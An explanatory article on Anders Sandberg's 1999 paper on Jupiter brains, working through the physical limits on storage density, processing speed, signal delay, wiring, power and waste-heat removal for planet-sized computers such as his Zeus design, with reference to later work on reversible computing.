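# Jupiter brains: Anders Sandberg's physical limits of planet-sized computers

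## What Sandberg's 1999 paper set out to do

A Jupiter brain is a hypothetical computer with the size or mass of a planet. Proponents usually picture it running minds as software, either one enormous intellect spread over billions of processors or a society of minds in virtual worlds. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, gave this description in the comments under his blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*. He added that the name is slightly misleading, since the machine may be very different in size from Jupiter and need not resemble a brain. In *The physics of information processing superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) asked how powerful such a machine could be under the known laws of physics.

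The phrase "Jupiter brain" is older than the paper. Sandberg remembers it catching on in the early 1990s on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, who hope to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology. When someone asked in August 1999 where it came from, Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Meme trace*, pointed to Keith Henson, who had the idea of converting the mass of Jupiter into computing hardware to run versions of himself. Sandberg guessed that the novelist Olaf Stapledon was the first author to suggest a planet-sized mind. *Lexicon of Terms*, a copy of a transhumanist glossary, also credits Henson. It classes the Jupiter brain as the typical "concentrated intelligence", a mind packed as densely as possible into a single volume to shorten the distance its internal signals travel.

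In 1999 Sandberg was 27 and worked in Stockholm on neural-network models of memory. The paper departed from that work, but he stars it in his publication list as one of the pieces he thinks best. On 28 December, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) announced it in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, which gave the title and abstract. The journal later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the name citations now use. It was small and promoted transhumanism, so it matters a little who checked the physics. Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, wrote in 2022 that he had been "an enthusiastic referee".

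The abstract opens by claiming that physics limits information processing and therefore the forms that intelligent beings and their civilizations can take. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021), a popular account of the paper, quotes Sandberg's reason for starting from physics, which is that its laws constrain intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology". We can therefore ask what a distant civilization could not do, even though nobody can predict what it will want or invent.

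Sandberg works with five constraints. Components have a minimum size, which limits how much memory and processing can fit in a given volume (density). A processing step takes at least as long as the physical process that carries it out (speed). No signal travels faster than light, so signals take time to cross a large machine, and the faster its processors are, the more processing steps that time spans (delay). The machine needs a power supply (energy) and a way to remove the heat that computation produces (heat). Density and speed depend mainly on what the machine is made of, so they can be worked out before its size is decided.

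### Density and speed

*Matrioshka Brains*, a set of course notes that summarises Sandberg's limits, gives storage figures for three kinds of matter. The first is diamondoid, a strong carbon material with a diamond-like structure that engineers would build atom by atom. It could hold about 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. The number of atoms sets this limit. A cubic centimetre of diamond contains roughly 1.8 × 10²³ atoms, or a little under 200 per bit. That density is far beyond present memory chips, but achieving it would require nothing more exotic than very good chemistry.

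White-dwarf matter could hold about 10³⁰ bits in the same volume. A white dwarf is the remnant of a burnt-out star, in which gravity has squeezed the atoms together until the electrons resist further compression. At a typical density of a tonne per cubic centimetre, that volume contains about 6 × 10²⁹ protons and neutrons, so the estimate is one or two bits for each.

For matter at the density of an atomic nucleus, such as the interior of a neutron star, the notes give about 10⁴⁰ bits per cubic centimetre. This figure is harder to accept than the others because nuclear matter has only about 10³⁸ protons and neutrons in that volume, so each would have to carry about a hundred bits. The notes also include under this heading quark–gluon plasmas, in which protons and neutrons dissolve into their constituents, and unspecified "weird" condensates. Presumably the extra states would have to come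 from this kind of finer structure.

Storing a bit is also easier than computing with it. In *Re: Hole in a box*, a discussion from the same circle, one participant thought a lattice of carbon-12 and carbon-13 nuclei in degenerate matter (the compressed state found in white dwarfs) would be stable enough to hold information, but conceded that it was "not obvious" how to process it there.

The limits on speed come from a link between time and energy. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, written in the same year as Sandberg's paper, gives the relevant result and credits it to Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy E needs at least

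Δt = πħ / 2E

to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Flipping a bit is a move of this kind. A faster flip takes more energy, and a device can put no more energy into a flip than its structure can survive.

Molecular devices are limited by their chemical bonds, which break at a few electronvolts. Putting one electronvolt into the formula gives a step of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, the shortest that the course notes list for molecular machinery. This is about a million times shorter than the cycle of an ordinary microprocessor, which *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* puts at around 10⁻⁹ seconds. Devices of nuclear matter could in principle reach 10⁻²⁴ seconds, the time scale of nuclear reactions. The corresponding energy is about a billion electronvolts, close to the rest energy of a proton. The last entry in the notes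 is 10⁻⁴³ seconds, roughly the Planck time, below which quantum effects of gravity become important and existing theory is no longer reliable. No one has proposed a device that would run at that rate.

### Physical bounds and design estimates

This literature contains two kinds of numbers that are easily confused. A physical bound is a maximum that follows from a law of physics. No design can exceed it if the physics behind it is right, but it may be so far above anything buildable that it is almost no use to an engineer. A design estimate is the performance of one particular design. It shows what is possible if the design's assumptions hold, and a better design can exceed it.

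The figure of 10²¹ bits for diamondoid falls somewhere in between. It limits what one material can do, and a civilization that learned to use another material would not be bound by it. A true bound on memory therefore can't depend on assumptions about materials. Such a bound is hard to find because, as Scientific American's *Information in the Holographic Universe* points out, nobody can calculate the ultimate capacity of a lump of matter by counting its parts without knowing what its most basic parts are. Physicists have revised their view of that several times.

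The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a way around the problem. His bound limits the number of distinguishable quantum states that a region can have, given only its energy and its size. Sandberg (2001), in *Bekenstein Bound*, states it as

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

where I is the information in bits, E the energy, R the radius of the region and c the speed of light. Writing the energy as mass M times c² turns this into I ≤ kMR, with k about 2.577 × 10⁴³ bits per metre-kilogram. The constant belongs with the radius. The course notes attach the same value to a "size D", and a reader who took D for the diameter would get an answer twice too large. Bekenstein derived the bound in an equivalent form that relates the entropy of a black hole to the area of its horizon, and a black hole is the object that actually reaches it.

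Lloyd calculated the corresponding limit for speed. If each operation needs the time given above, a computer with total energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd imagined a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" and counted all of its mass as energy, about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Parallel processing does not raise this limit, because if the energy is spread over a million logic gates, each gate runs a million times more slowly. Lloyd explains that real laptops fall so far short because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles and because they use billions of electrons to register a single bit. He also warns that computers may never reach the limits he derives.

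Sandberg works out a design called Zeus in an appendix. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* describes it as a diamondoid sphere 18,000 kilometres across with about 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. These figures are consistent, since they imply a density of 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre, the density of diamond. For a mass of 1.07 × 10²⁵ kilograms and a radius of 9 × 10⁶ metres, the Bekenstein bound is about 2.5 × 10⁷⁵ bits.

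The same sphere has a volume of about 3 × 10²⁷ cubic centimetres. If diamondoid memory filled all of it at 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre, Zeus would store 3 × 10⁴⁸ bits, some 27 orders of magnitude below the bound. But Zeus keeps its memory and processors in an outer shell about 1.35 kilometres thick and uses the interior for communication links. Even if memory filled the whole shell, it could store only about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ bits, 30 orders of magnitude below the bound.

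The comparison is similar for speed. Lloyd's limit for Zeus's mass is about 6 × 10⁷⁵ operations per second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a figure of 10⁴² for a planet-sized computer, which *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* repeats. That is nearly 34 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit.

Most of this difference arises because the bounds treat all of the computer's mass-energy as available for computation. Matter in that condition would no longer be a solid, let alone a diamond, so neither bound can predict what a planet-sized computer would do. The design estimate, in contrast, may be too low, because Zeus is not necessarily the best use of its mass that physics allows.

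Robert Bradbury, a programmer who was designing giant computers of his own, preferred technology that already existed or soon would. In *M-Brain memories* (1999), he remarked that Sandberg's storage figures went down to Bekenstein's limit, well past anything he could imagine building. *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* calls Sandberg's study "pioneering" for its early treatment of transmission, noise and error correction, but describes the use of the Bekenstein bound in such estimates as practical rather than "entirely sound from the conceptual point of view". This dispute hardly matters for Sandberg's Zeus design, because the bound could be wrong by a factor of a billion and still be far above the capacity of diamondoid memory.

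### Larger and denser designs, and life as software

Zeus is the most modest of the machines in the paper. Sandberg also considered a computer that encloses a star, and Vice reports his view that advanced civilizations might well power computers on that scale with Dyson spheres, structures that surround a star and capture its light. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury described a nest of shells around a star, each running on the waste heat of the warmer shell inside it. He expected the shells together to use 80 to 90 per cent of the star's energy, against about 30 per cent for a single shell. The design is known as a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls.

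Sandberg's third design aims for density instead, using the matter of a neutron star. Transhumanists had discussed this idea before, too. The *Lexicon of Terms* has an entry for the "neuron star", a dense mind built from a neutron star, and credits the term to the writer Damien Broderick in 1996. In theory, such a machine would have far more storage and speed. But it depends on the least certain of the figures above, and on a way of computing in nuclear matter that nobody has described.

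The paper also covers even more speculative devices, which Sandberg filed under "exotica". One was the quantum computer, which he considered the natural choice for machinery at the scale of molecules or smaller and "qualitatively more powerful than classical computers". Engineers have since built quantum computers, but the other devices remain conjecture. A black hole might serve as a processor if the information that falls into it comes out again in Hawking radiation, the faint glow that theory predicts black holes emit. Wormholes, hypothetical tunnels between distant parts of space and time, would be "extremely useful" for communication, because a signal could take a short cut instead of crossing the whole machine.

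The paper's subtitle, "Daily Life Among the Jupiter Brains", reflects its boldest claim, which is about the inhabitants. Sandberg argues that as a civilization pushes its information processing towards the limits of physics, individuals will at some point find it advantageous "to exist as software rather than (biological) hardware". A software being would need fewer resources, which would be growing scarce, and could extend itself whenever its underlying technology improved.

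Physical limits on matter and energy give a civilization a reason to economise, but this conclusion also assumes that a computer can run minds and that people would accept the change. If both assumptions hold, the machine's constraints also constrain the lives inside it. For example, a delay between two processors would delay someone's thought or a conversation.

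## Size, signal delay and wiring

A computer gains room for processors and memory as it grows, but a solid one eventually becomes too heavy for its own material. *Matrioshka Brains* puts the limit for diamondoid at 10,000 kilometres, the size at which the pressure at the centre equals the energy that binds the atoms there. The central pressure of a uniform sphere is

P = (2π/3) G ρ² R²

where G is the gravitational constant, ρ the density and R the radius. Pulling diamond apart takes about 7.4 electronvolts per atom, or 2.1 × 10¹¹ joules per cubic metre. That corresponds to a pressure of 210 gigapascals, about two million atmospheres, which the centre of a diamond sphere reaches at a radius of 11,000 kilometres. The figure in the notes is therefore about right, and it must be a radius. The criterion is crude, though. Even pressure from all sides squeezes a crystal before it breaks it, while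 a body full of channels and moving parts would probably fail sooner than solid diamond.

Zeus, with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, would have a central pressure of about 140 gigapascals, two-thirds of the maximum. A diamond sphere as large as Jupiter would have a central pressure about forty times the maximum, so a solid Jupiter brain must be smaller than Jupiter.

A builder could avoid the problem by dividing the computer into separate bodies. In IEEE Spectrum (2024), an engineering magazine, Sandberg warned that a planet-scale computer with too much of its mass in one place "could implode under its own weight". The article concludes that it would be better to spread the planet's mass into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate nodes around a star, which could also collect sunlight more easily. But signals would have much farther to travel. Light crosses Zeus in 0.06 seconds, while it would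 take almost six and a half minutes to cross a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

### How large a system can stay in step

Whether 0.06 seconds is a long time depends on how fast the processors are. The delay ratio, S, compares the two:

S = size / (step time × signal speed)

S is the time a signal needs to cross the system divided by the time of one processing step. When S is low, a result from one part can reach all the others before their next step, and the machine works as a single unit. Distant parts of a machine with high S must use results that are many steps out of date.

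The course notes give the human brain an S of 1, based on a size of 10 centimetres, a step of a millisecond and a signal speed of 100 metres per second. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* instead compares the brain's signal delays, which run from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds, with neurons that fire at most 100 times a second, and gets a ratio between 0.1 and 10. For a microprocessor with nanosecond steps, the post gives 0.3.

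Zeus with nanosecond steps has an S of 6 × 10⁷. On a scale where each step lasts one second, a message from one side to the other would take nearly two years. This is a best case, because it assumes that signals travel through empty space. Light moves about 2.4 times more slowly in diamond, so solid diamond links would raise S to about 1.4 × 10⁸. Faster processors would also raise S, to at least 6 × 10¹³ with steps of 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, the limit for molecular machinery.

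We can also turn the ratio around and ask how large a system can be if it has to stay in step. A signal needs a time of 2R/c to cross a sphere of radius R. Keeping S at or below 1 means that this time cannot exceed the step time t, so

R ≤ ct/2

If a signal must be able to cross the whole computer in one step of length t, the computer's radius can be at most ct/2, where c is the speed of light. Nanosecond steps allow a radius of 15 centimetres. A computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, a little less than Earth's, could take only 25 steps a second, and Zeus about 17. If a part has to send a request and receive the answer within one step, the limit on the radius is halved to ct/4.

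Sandberg's answer is to give up on keeping the whole machine in step at its fastest rate. He proposes a hierarchy of regions that are each synchronised internally and exchange results with one another more slowly. The formula gives the fastest common rate for each level:

| Radius of region | Shortest common step | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 1 nanosecond | 1 billion |
| 150 m | 1 microsecond | 1 million |
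| 150 km | 1 millisecond | 1,000 |
| 9,000 km (Zeus) | 60 milliseconds | 17 |

A processor in such a machine would work mostly with its neighbours, send summaries to the wider region less often, and contribute to a planet-wide result a few times a second. The course notes describe the human brain as a rudimentary example of this. They also mention a looser arrangement, in which independent compartments rarely interact. Sandberg points out that the outside universe might seem to move at a convenient speed to a hierarchical civilization as a whole, even if it seemed frozen to individual members.

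In *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018), Jeffrey Shainline of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reached the same formula from the study of brains. He considers networks that compute with electronics and communicate with light. He starts from the premise that neurons combine information by firing in rhythm, with fast rhythms inside small regions and slower ones across large regions. One neuron can draw another into its rhythm only if its signal arrives within a single cycle. At a frequency f and signal speed v, the largest group that can synchronise is therefore v/f across. For signals travelling at the speed of light, this gives a radius of ct/2, where t is the length of one cycle.

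Shainline checks this against the human cortex, where signals travel at about 2 metres per second and rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles a second seem to coordinate distant areas. At 6 cycles a second the formula gives 33 centimetres. An unfolded cortex has an area of 0.095 square metres, the same as a square with 31-centimetre sides. Shainline compares neuron counts, 19 billion predicted against 16 billion observed, but he calculates the width of a neuron from the observed count, so he is really testing the cortex's size. The test is also loose, because the range of rhythms allows anything from 25 to 50 centimetres. Still, the match is some evidence that signal delay affects how large a brain can usefully be.

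If signals travelled as light, a large data centre of about 100,000 square metres could combine information from its whole area a million times a second. A network covering the Earth's surface could do so four times a second, the slow end of the range that Shainline uses for the cortex. The second figure is cautious, because light travels 75,000 kilometres in a quarter of a second and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. That leaves time for a reply, even at the lower speed of light in glass fibre. Shainline estimates that a synchronised group using light could contain ten billion times as many synapses (connections between neurons) as the brain's slow fibres allow, even though each optical synapse would be about a thousand times wider. He concedes that space for cooling and long fibres might reduce the advantage to a factor of 100,000.

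Shainline does not think the hierarchy can be extended indefinitely. An asteroid 60 kilometres across could work as one system at 1,000 cycles a second, but asteroids can be millions of kilometres apart, so signals between them could take several seconds or more. He expects that networks on different asteroids would be separate minds, and that messages between them would be like speech between people.

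### Zeus and the space its links take up

These calculations leave out the space needed to carry signals. Sandberg warns in his blog post that he ignores wiring, which is likely to be significant if everything has to connect to everything else. In Zeus, wiring determines the whole layout.

*How to Make a Jupiter Brain* describes a diamondoid sphere surrounded by a shield, which protects it from radiation and carries the radiators that release its heat into space. Fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power. The sphere has 1.8 times the mass of Earth, or about half a per cent of Jupiter's mass. Nearly all of it has to be carbon, which Sandberg suggests taking from the cores of gas giants or extracting from stars.

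The sphere contains a network of fairly independent nodes that process information, store it, or do both. The nodes consist of molecular memory and quantum-dot circuits, which compute with electrons confined in tiny specks of material. They communicate by light, either through fibres and other waveguides or in beams through vacuum. Waveguides seem the more likely interpretation, because the sphere's mass implies the full density of diamond and most of the interior would therefore have to be solid.

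Sandberg assumes a small-world network because linking every node directly to every other would take too many links. A million nodes would need about 500 billion links, and doubling the number of nodes would roughly quadruple that. The idea of a small-world network comes from the mathematicians Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, and is explained in *How small worlds work*, a Cornell news item. Each node has many links to nearby nodes, and a few random links join nodes that are far apart, so a message can reach any node in a small number of hops. In Zeus, 1 per cent of the links are long-range.

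That 1 per cent takes up almost all of the space, because a long link in Zeus is extraordinarily long. Sandberg's layout, the cortex model, leaves only the 1.35-kilometre outer shell for the nodes, much as the brain's cortex is a thin outer layer. The shell's share of the sphere's volume is about three times its thickness divided by the radius:

3 × 1.35 / 9,000 = 0.00045

The shell therefore takes up 0.045 per cent of the sphere's volume, and the links take up the rest. The shell's volume is still about 1.4 billion cubic kilometres, slightly more than that of all the Earth's oceans.

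The links could plausibly need this much room, despite being so few, because they are so long. The average straight-line distance between two random points on a sphere's surface is 4R/3, or 12,000 kilometres for Zeus. There are about 2,200 cubic metres of interior for each cubic metre of shell. Spread over 12,000 kilometres, that volume makes a cable with a cross-section of less than 2 square centimetres, about as thick as a finger. If each waveguide took up one square micrometre, roughly what the wavelength of light requires, the cable would contain nearly 200 million of them, a reasonable number for a cubic metre packed with molecular computers.

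By the same reasoning, doubling the machine's radius would increase its volume eightfold but also double the length of every long link, leaving room for only four times as many links and therefore four times as many nodes. The surface area would also increase fourfold, so the shell would stay the same thickness. A bigger Zeus would have more computing power in total but less per kilogram.

This assumes that the number of links per node stays constant, which may be too optimistic. Shainline estimates that each node in a random network of 100,000 nodes needs about 400 links for messages to arrive in two hops on average, and that each node in a network of a million needs more than a thousand. A small-world network can use fewer links if messages take more hops, but each relay adds some delay. The network also needs a way to find its short routes. The Cornell item reports that Jon Kleinberg proved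 that the Watts-Strogatz model does not explain how messages travel so quickly through real human networks. A short route may exist even if no node has enough information to choose it. Zeus's designers could presumably give its nodes a map of the network, which people passing on letters do not have.

Nodes could be scattered through the whole sphere instead of confined to a shell as in the cortex model. Their average separation would be 36R/35, about a quarter less than in the shell. But coolant would have to carry their heat out of the interior, and its pipes would take up space. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* reports that Sandberg found the cortex layout the most "volume-efficient" and the best for cooling.

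Earlier estimates left much less room for wiring. *Jupiter brain substrate*, a mailing-list message from May 1999, assumed that computers would make up 10 per cent of a Jupiter brain's mass, more than 200 times Zeus's share by volume. It estimated 10⁴³ million instructions per second for a machine 100,000 kilometres across. A solid diamondoid body of that size would also far exceed the mechanical limit.

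### Whether a smaller computer would be better

If signal delay and wiring both get worse with size, perhaps nobody would want a computer as large as a planet. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) describes a version of this argument by the physicist Frank Wilczek. In a computer running at 10 gigahertz, not far above the speed of ordinary machines, light travels only about 3 centimetres in one step. Fast artificial thinking therefore works best in small spaces, and a very advanced civilization might choose to stay small.

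Suppose a program has to look up a series of facts stored at random places in Zeus's shell, and each fact determines where to look next. Signals take an average of 0.04 seconds each way, so the program can make about 12 lookups a second, however fast the processors are. A desktop computer with enough memory to hold the same facts would finish far sooner.

Signal delay hardly affects other tasks. In a search through a trillion possible designs, each processor can check its own share and communicate only when it finds something. In a weather simulation, each patch of air depends at each moment on the patches next to it, so only neighbours have to stay closely synchronised. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* makes the same distinction. A larger computer is always better if total capacity is what matters, but the speed of light sets a maximum size if the parts have to stay synchronised.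 Wilczek's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a planet could be one very fast mind, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone would build a planet-sized computer.

A civilization could instead build many small computers, but it would have to decide how far apart to put them. Sandberg (2001), in *Concentrated Intelligence*, judged that a mind packed into a dense volume would be less flexible than a distributed one but probably more efficient. Bradbury argued in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* that computers placed close together heat one another, and that at some point the material needed to shield them takes away more computing power than the shorter paths add. In May 1999, several months before his paper appeared, Sandberg thought a Jupiter-sized brain unlikely unless there was a strong need for very fast and dense communication. He also agreed that such a large object would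 be a visible target for enemies.

For a society of minds, the important speed is that of each individual mind. A software mind that works like a human brain but runs a million times faster would complete its neurons' 10-millisecond steps in 10 nanoseconds. By the formula above, it stays synchronized if it fits inside a sphere 3 metres across. Zeus has room for enormous numbers of such minds, and none of them would notice a delay in its own thoughts.

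On Zeus, a message between two minds on opposite sides of the planet, each running about a million times faster than a human, would take 17 hours of their own time to arrive. At a thousand times human speed it would take a minute, and at human speed they could talk as easily as two people on the telephone. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* discusses how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks up into smaller units, and gives the example of Magellan's expedition, which was out of touch with home for three years.

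## Energy supply and waste heat

A computer turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat, and a planet-sized one can lose that heat only through its surface. Volume grows faster than surface area, so cooling gets harder with size. Physics limits how little heat a computation can produce and how much heat a surface can radiate, and these limits determine how hard cooling gets.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found the minimum heat in 1961. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) explains it with simple addition. A computer that adds 2 and 2 keeps only the answer, 4, which could equally have come from 1 and 3. The computer has lost information, and the loss has a physical cost. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

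kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists in Delft and Zaragoza have erased a single bit held in a quantum nanomagnet and measured the heat, as TU Delft reported in *Challenging the physical limits of a computation*.

Ordinary chips use about a million times this minimum energy per switching operation, according to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on circuit design. In *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), Hannah Earley, then a mathematician at Cambridge, estimated a factor of 100 million for conventional computers and attributed this to the demands of speed and reliability.

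### The largest computer that radiation can cool

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the other limit. A surface at temperature T radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg applies the law to a sphere that produces P watts of heat in every cubic metre. The sphere produces (4/3)πR³P in total and radiates 4πR²σT⁴. Setting these equal gives the largest possible radius:

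R = 3σT⁴ / P

This assumes that heat flows easily from the interior to the surface. Sandberg also allows a temperature of 3,600 K, above which he expects molecular matter to melt. That is high for a diamondoid machine, since diamond at low pressure turns to graphite well below that temperature. The table gives his radii and, in the last column, the radii from the same formula at room temperature.

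| Hardware | Heat per cubic metre | Largest radius at 3,600 K | Largest radius at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | 100 million watts | 29 cm | 0.014 mm |
| Human brain | 14,300 watts | 2 km | 10 cm |
| Quantum-dot logic | 61,787 watts | 470 m | 2 cm |
| Quantum-dot logic at 3% speed | 62 watts | 470 km | 22 m |

A human brain, which would have a radius of about 7 centimetres if it were a ball, is just small enough to cool itself this way at room temperature. The table includes nothing the size of a planet, but Sandberg finds that a planet-sized machine at 3,600 K could produce only 1 to 10 watts per cubic metre.

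He remarks that "it really pays off being able to run it hot". The largest radius grows as T⁴, so the volume, and with it the total computation, grows as T¹² if the hardware produces the same heat at any temperature. (His formula for the total has a coefficient of 108π, which should be 36π.)

Sandberg then divides the permitted heat by Landauer's minimum to find how many bits the machine can erase. For the 3,600 K planet he gets 6.7 × 10¹⁹ to 6.7 × 10²⁰ bits per cubic metre per second. The correct range is 2.9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.9 × 10²⁰. He appears to have used the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural one.

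His figure for a planet at 3 K has the same error and a much larger one. He keeps the allowance of 1 to 10 watts and gets about 10²³ erasures, over a thousand times more than for the hot planet. But a surface at 3 K radiates two trillion times less than one at 3,600 K. Reducing the allowance by that factor gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ to 1.7 × 10¹¹ erasures, far fewer than for the hot planet. Even this is too high, because background radiation at 2.7 K would return about two-thirds of the heat.

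### Zeus's heat budget

If Zeus has a surface temperature of 300 K, each square metre radiates 459 watts and the whole surface radiates 4.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than 20,000 times humanity's present power use.

Heat would limit Zeus long before a shortage of fuel did. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules, so Zeus's reactors would need about 730 kilograms of hydrogen a second. At that rate, the hydrogen in the Earth's oceans would last nearly seven billion years. The reactors are outside the shield, so their waste heat need not pass through the computer.

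At Landauer's minimum, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ watts is enough to erase 1.6 × 10³⁸ bits a second. This is a physical limit for any computer with a surface of that size and temperature, whatever its design. If memory filled the shell, Zeus would hold about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ bits and could erase each of them only once every 100 days. Zeus could reach Bostrom's 10⁴² operations a second only if it erased no more than one bit in every 6,000 operations.

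A hotter surface would let the computer erase more bits per second. Radiated power grows as T⁴ and the energy needed to erase a bit grows as T, so the erasure rate grows as T³. At 30 K, Zeus could erase only a thousandth as many bits per second, but each erasure would take a tenth of the energy. A civilization with plenty of time and little fuel would therefore prefer a colder computer than a civilization in a hurry would.

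Cooling a computer with a refrigerator does not reduce the total minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Moving one joule of heat from 4 K to 300 K takes at least 74 joules of work, so erasing a bit at 4 K and releasing the heat at 300 K takes at least as much energy as erasing it at 300 K. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a superconducting memory bit that operates at −269°C and uses an estimated five times Landauer's minimum energy. The energy needed for refrigeration considerably reduces its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

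In space, a cold computer doesn't need a refrigerator if its radiators are large enough. Sandberg suggests putting a reflector between the radiators and the Sun, so that they face only starlight and the 3 K background. For a very cold system, even heat from the back of the reflector might be a problem, so he would move the machine to the outer solar system. Folding the surface into fins is of limited use because, as Earley points out, all the heat must still pass through the smallest convex surface enclosing the machine. The radiators therefore have to extend outwards.

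### Reversible computing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat that a computer must release when it erases information, but no minimum for computation itself. Landauer considered a computer that never deletes anything, but gave up on the idea because a record of every step would soon fill the memory. His colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973. The computer runs a calculation forward, saves the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns the rest of its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. In its simplest form, this method takes twice as long as running the calculation forward only.

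A reversible computer still produces some heat, because changing a voltage warms the wire, and a faster change warms it more. Power is heat per step times steps per second, so if the heat per step is proportional to the speed, power is proportional to the speed squared. Earley says in von Hippel (2025), *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its power to a quarter, so two such chips do the work of one fast chip using half the power.

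A reversible computer releases less heat per step when it runs more slowly, so its computing power can grow faster than its surface area. Suppose that its processors fill a sphere of radius R and run at a fraction s of full speed. Their heat grows as R³s², while the heat the surface can shed grows as R². The highest sustainable speed therefore falls as 1/√R, and the total computation, R³s, grows as R^2.5. In an ordinary computer, where every step releases a fixed amount of heat, the total can grow only as R². Doubling the radius would make an ordinary computer four times as powerful and a reversible one 5.7 times as powerful.

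Sandberg gets the same exponent in his post. Michael Frank, who began working on reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s, had derived early results of this kind, and Earley proved that no classical or quantum design can do better. Her limit applies to computation that runs indefinitely on a steady power supply. The exponent falls for objects close to gravitational collapse, but Zeus is far from that point, since it would have to shrink to a radius of 1.6 centimetres to become a black hole.

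A computer that produced no heat could run at a rate proportional to R³. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described such a machine, in which perfectly elastic billiard balls compute by bouncing off one another on a frictionless table. Bennett calculated that even with perfect equipment, the shifting gravity of turbulent gas in nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Correcting these errors would require discarding information, which releases heat.

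Zeus cannot run at full speed without overheating. Its shell has a volume of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres, and quantum-dot logic running at full speed throughout would produce 8.5 × 10²² watts, about 180,000 times what the surface can radiate at 300 K. If each step released a fixed amount of heat, the shell would have to run at 1/180,000 of full speed. Reversible logic only has to slow down by the square root of that factor, about 430, to 0.23 per cent of full speed, so it does 430 times as much computation for the same heat.

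The exponent of 2.5 does not apply to Zeus because it was derived for processors that fill the volume. In the cortex model, the links take up the interior and the shell stays the same thickness as the machine grows. Heat, surface area and total computation therefore all grow as R². Reversible logic makes Zeus far more powerful at any given size, but this advantage does not increase with size.

Slower processors also make signal delay less serious. If each step takes a nanosecond at full speed, slowing down reduces Zeus's delay ratio from 6 × 10⁷ to about 1.4 × 10⁵, and the radius of the largest region that can stay synchronized grows from 15 centimetres to 64 metres. Software minds would run about 2,300 times faster than a human instead of a million times faster, and a message across the planet would take a little over two minutes of their own time instead of 17 hours.

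### Reversible chips by 2026

Engineers have built reversible chips, but these save far less energy than Zeus would require. Earley co-founded a London company, Vaire Computing, which Frank later joined. In August 2025, its test chip, Ice River, used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Zeus would need to cut the heat per step by 99.8 per cent from its full-speed value.

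In Ice River, voltages rise and fall gradually, and a resonator on the chip recovers part of the energy for the next operation. Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply of this kind. Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*) that the team had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple, using only shift registers and adders.

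Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes the company's early chips as proof of concept rather than commercial products. Von Hippel reports theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times more efficient than ordinary ones, and a plan for a competitive product by 2027 or 2028. Vaire, which has a commercial interest in the technology, states a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years".

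*RENESIS* gives a reason to use reversible logic even when chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. In the energy-recovering circuits it studies, erasing a bit means discharging a component completely, which uses as much energy as an ordinary switching operation. Avoiding an erasure therefore saves far more than kT ln 2. But reversible circuits need extra lines and extra steps to undo their work, and these offset some of the saving.

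Other hardware has come closer to the minimum. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting adder from 2019 that released about 24 kT per junction. The design most similar to Zeus's circuits is the physicist Daniel Loss's proposal to compute with electron spins in quantum dots. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (2026), Loss calculates that a gate would use about 100 times kT ln 2 at 4 K with the losses he assumes for a demonstrated device. A better device, which he considers within reach, could use less than kT ln 2. Nobody has built a computer this way, but the calculation supports Sandberg's choice of quantum dots.

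### Coolant and Bradbury's objection

A machine that pumps its heat to the surface does not have to rely on heat flowing there by itself, but the pipes take up room. In his post, Sandberg models this with an equation for V, the volume of computing material in a sphere of radius R:

V′(R) = 4πR² − PV/X

X is the heat that a square metre of pipe can carry. Each new layer of the sphere has an area of 4πR², and pipes carrying heat from everything below it take up PV/X of that area. For a large sphere, V approaches 4πR²X/P, which is the volume of a layer X/P thick covering the surface.

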